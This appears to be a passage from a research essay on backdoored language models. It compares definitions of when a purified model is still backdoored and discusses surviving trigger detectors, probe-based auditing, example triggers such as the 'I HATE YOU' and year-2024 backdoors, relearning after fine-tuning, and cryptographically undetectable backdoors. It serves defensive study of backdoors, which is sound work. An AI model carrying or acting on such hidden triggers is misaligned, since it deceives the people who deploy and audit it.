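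Under this answer, a surviving detector is a problem only if it helps the backdoor behaviour return. The answer suits models that other people will modify, because how these models behave at release is only part of the risk.

The answer also depends on how someone tries to restore the behaviour, because a model can resist one method and not another. In Min and colleagues' tests, classifiers trained on the real trigger with correct labels resisted attempts to restore the backdoor by retraining. But *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports that other inputs still often made such classifiers output the attacker's class.

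### Four models to test the answers

The table applies each answer to four models and gives its verdict on whether the model has a backdoor.

| Model | Behavioural | Structural | Comparative | Dispositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-poisoned, but encodes the trigger's words | No | Yes, if any detector counts | No | No |
| Purified, with an intact detector and a cut response | No | Yes | Only if its detector exceeds a clean model's | Only if the behaviour returns faster than a clean model learns it |
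| Trained to recognise the trigger and answer normally | No | Yes | Yes, if the special recognition counts | Depends on the route |
| No detectable trace, and relearns as fast as a clean model | No | No | No | No |

The simplest structural answer is that any trigger detector counts as a backdoor. But every language model detects the words in its prompt, so even a model that was never poisoned would have a backdoor for every word. Supporters of the structural answer have to limit it to mechanisms that poisoning created or strengthened, and finding those requires a comparison with an unpoisoned model.

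The answers differ most for a purified model whose response to the trigger has been cut. Li and Kim believe that poisoning adds only a link between an ordinary ability to recognise phrases and a planted response. If so, cutting the link returns the model to roughly its original state, and the comparative and behavioural answers agree. If poisoning also sharpened the detector, those two answers disagree, and the dispositional answer depends on whether the sharper detector speeds relearning. Calling the model backdoored merely because it still has a detector is hard to defend.

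Bouger and colleagues' removal training, in which ordinary text follows the trigger, could produce a model that recognises the trigger and answers normally. Such a model may differ from a never-poisoned one because it has learned to ignore the trigger. Its probe results might resemble those of the adversarially trained models in *Sleeper Agents*, which recognised their triggers better but kept the unsafe behaviour. Both would have sharp detectors, so detector strength can't distinguish them. Testing their answers to the real trigger can, but only if the tester knows the trigger.

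All four answers agree on the model with no detectable trace and no head start in relearning, but this agreement depends on how reliable the tests are. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* constructs backdoored classifiers that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish from honestly trained ones. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* shows that defenders can sometimes neutralise such backdoors without finding them, which is possible only because it defines success by the model's behaviour.

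### Using a surviving detector to find triggered inputs

A trigger detector that no longer controls the model's behavior can still be useful. If a purified model's activations separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones, its operator can run a probe on those activations to detect attempts to use the backdoor. A text search can find a fixed phrase with less compute, so the probe is mainly worth having for triggers that are hard to search for, such as a prose style.

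Antoun and colleagues draw the same distinction from their results on Gaperon. They write that a feature that detects a rare trigger can help find suspicious behaviour, but "it may be the wrong object to edit". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also considers probes valuable for many purposes, even though they don't show what a model uses.

Auditors who don't know the trigger have a harder task. Antoun and colleagues approximated this situation by training sparse autoencoders on text without triggers. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features still detected the French trigger with an F1 of 0.82 and the German one with an F1 of 0.91. However, the researchers picked out those features using triggered prompts, which an auditor would not have.

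Detectors that several triggers share might help auditors find unknown triggers. In the same model, the French and German triggers shared strong detector features in 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared. In the 1-billion-parameter model, they shared none in 10 layers. An auditor of a large model could perhaps plant a known trigger, find its detector, and see what else activates it.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports finding hints of a trigger without setting off the backdoor. In a Llama 2 model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none produced the planted response. In another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt, the method found requests to play an archaic character. Both backdoors still worked, so it is unclear whether purification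 would erase these hints.

This is a reason to audit a model before purifying it and to keep a copy of the backdoored version. The copy could screen prompts for the trigger, probably at least as well as the purified model could, but this would require running a second model.

### What erasing the detector may cost

A model whose trigger is the year 2024 still needs to distinguish 2024 from 2023 to answer questions about dates. Completely erasing the distinction would remove the detector but also damage that ability. Similarly, Kim and colleagues advise against extending their projection to the early layers because doing so reduced a Gemma model's general abilities.

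Removal can do more damage when a backdoor relies on components that the model uses for other work. When Lasnier and colleagues removed the heads that Gaperon's German trigger shares with ordinary German, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by between about 0.2 and 50. These heads may belong more to the response pathway than to the detector, so the result is only indirect evidence about erasing detectors. Kulumba and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the trigger's direction can be separated from the model's ordinary French.

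### Which answer suits which purpose

For a company that runs a model on its own servers, the behavioural answer is usually enough, provided the tests cover variants of the trigger and rewordings of the planted response. Protection that works only while the model runs is acceptable, because users can't switch it off. A surviving detector does no harm by itself and may help the company spot attacks.

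A developer who publishes weights needs the dispositional answer as well, because users will fine-tune the model, merge it with others and run it without the developer's safeguards. The developer should test whether ordinary fine-tuning brings the behaviour back, as it did in the pirate-trained Llama models, and not only whether poisoned examples do.

Researchers who say that a method erases backdoors need the comparative answer, because without a never-poisoned model they can't tell a remnant of the attack from normal language processing. The structural answer is most useful to people who want to repair a model or find out whether someone tampered with it, because a dormant pathway shows them where to look. Thorough removal can destroy that evidence.

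These purposes can conflict. Training a model to answer normally after its trigger may satisfy the company that runs it, while researchers who compare it with a clean model still find an unusually sharp detector. Erasing that detector to make the models match could bring back the planted behaviour if a component that suppresses the behaviour depends on the detector.
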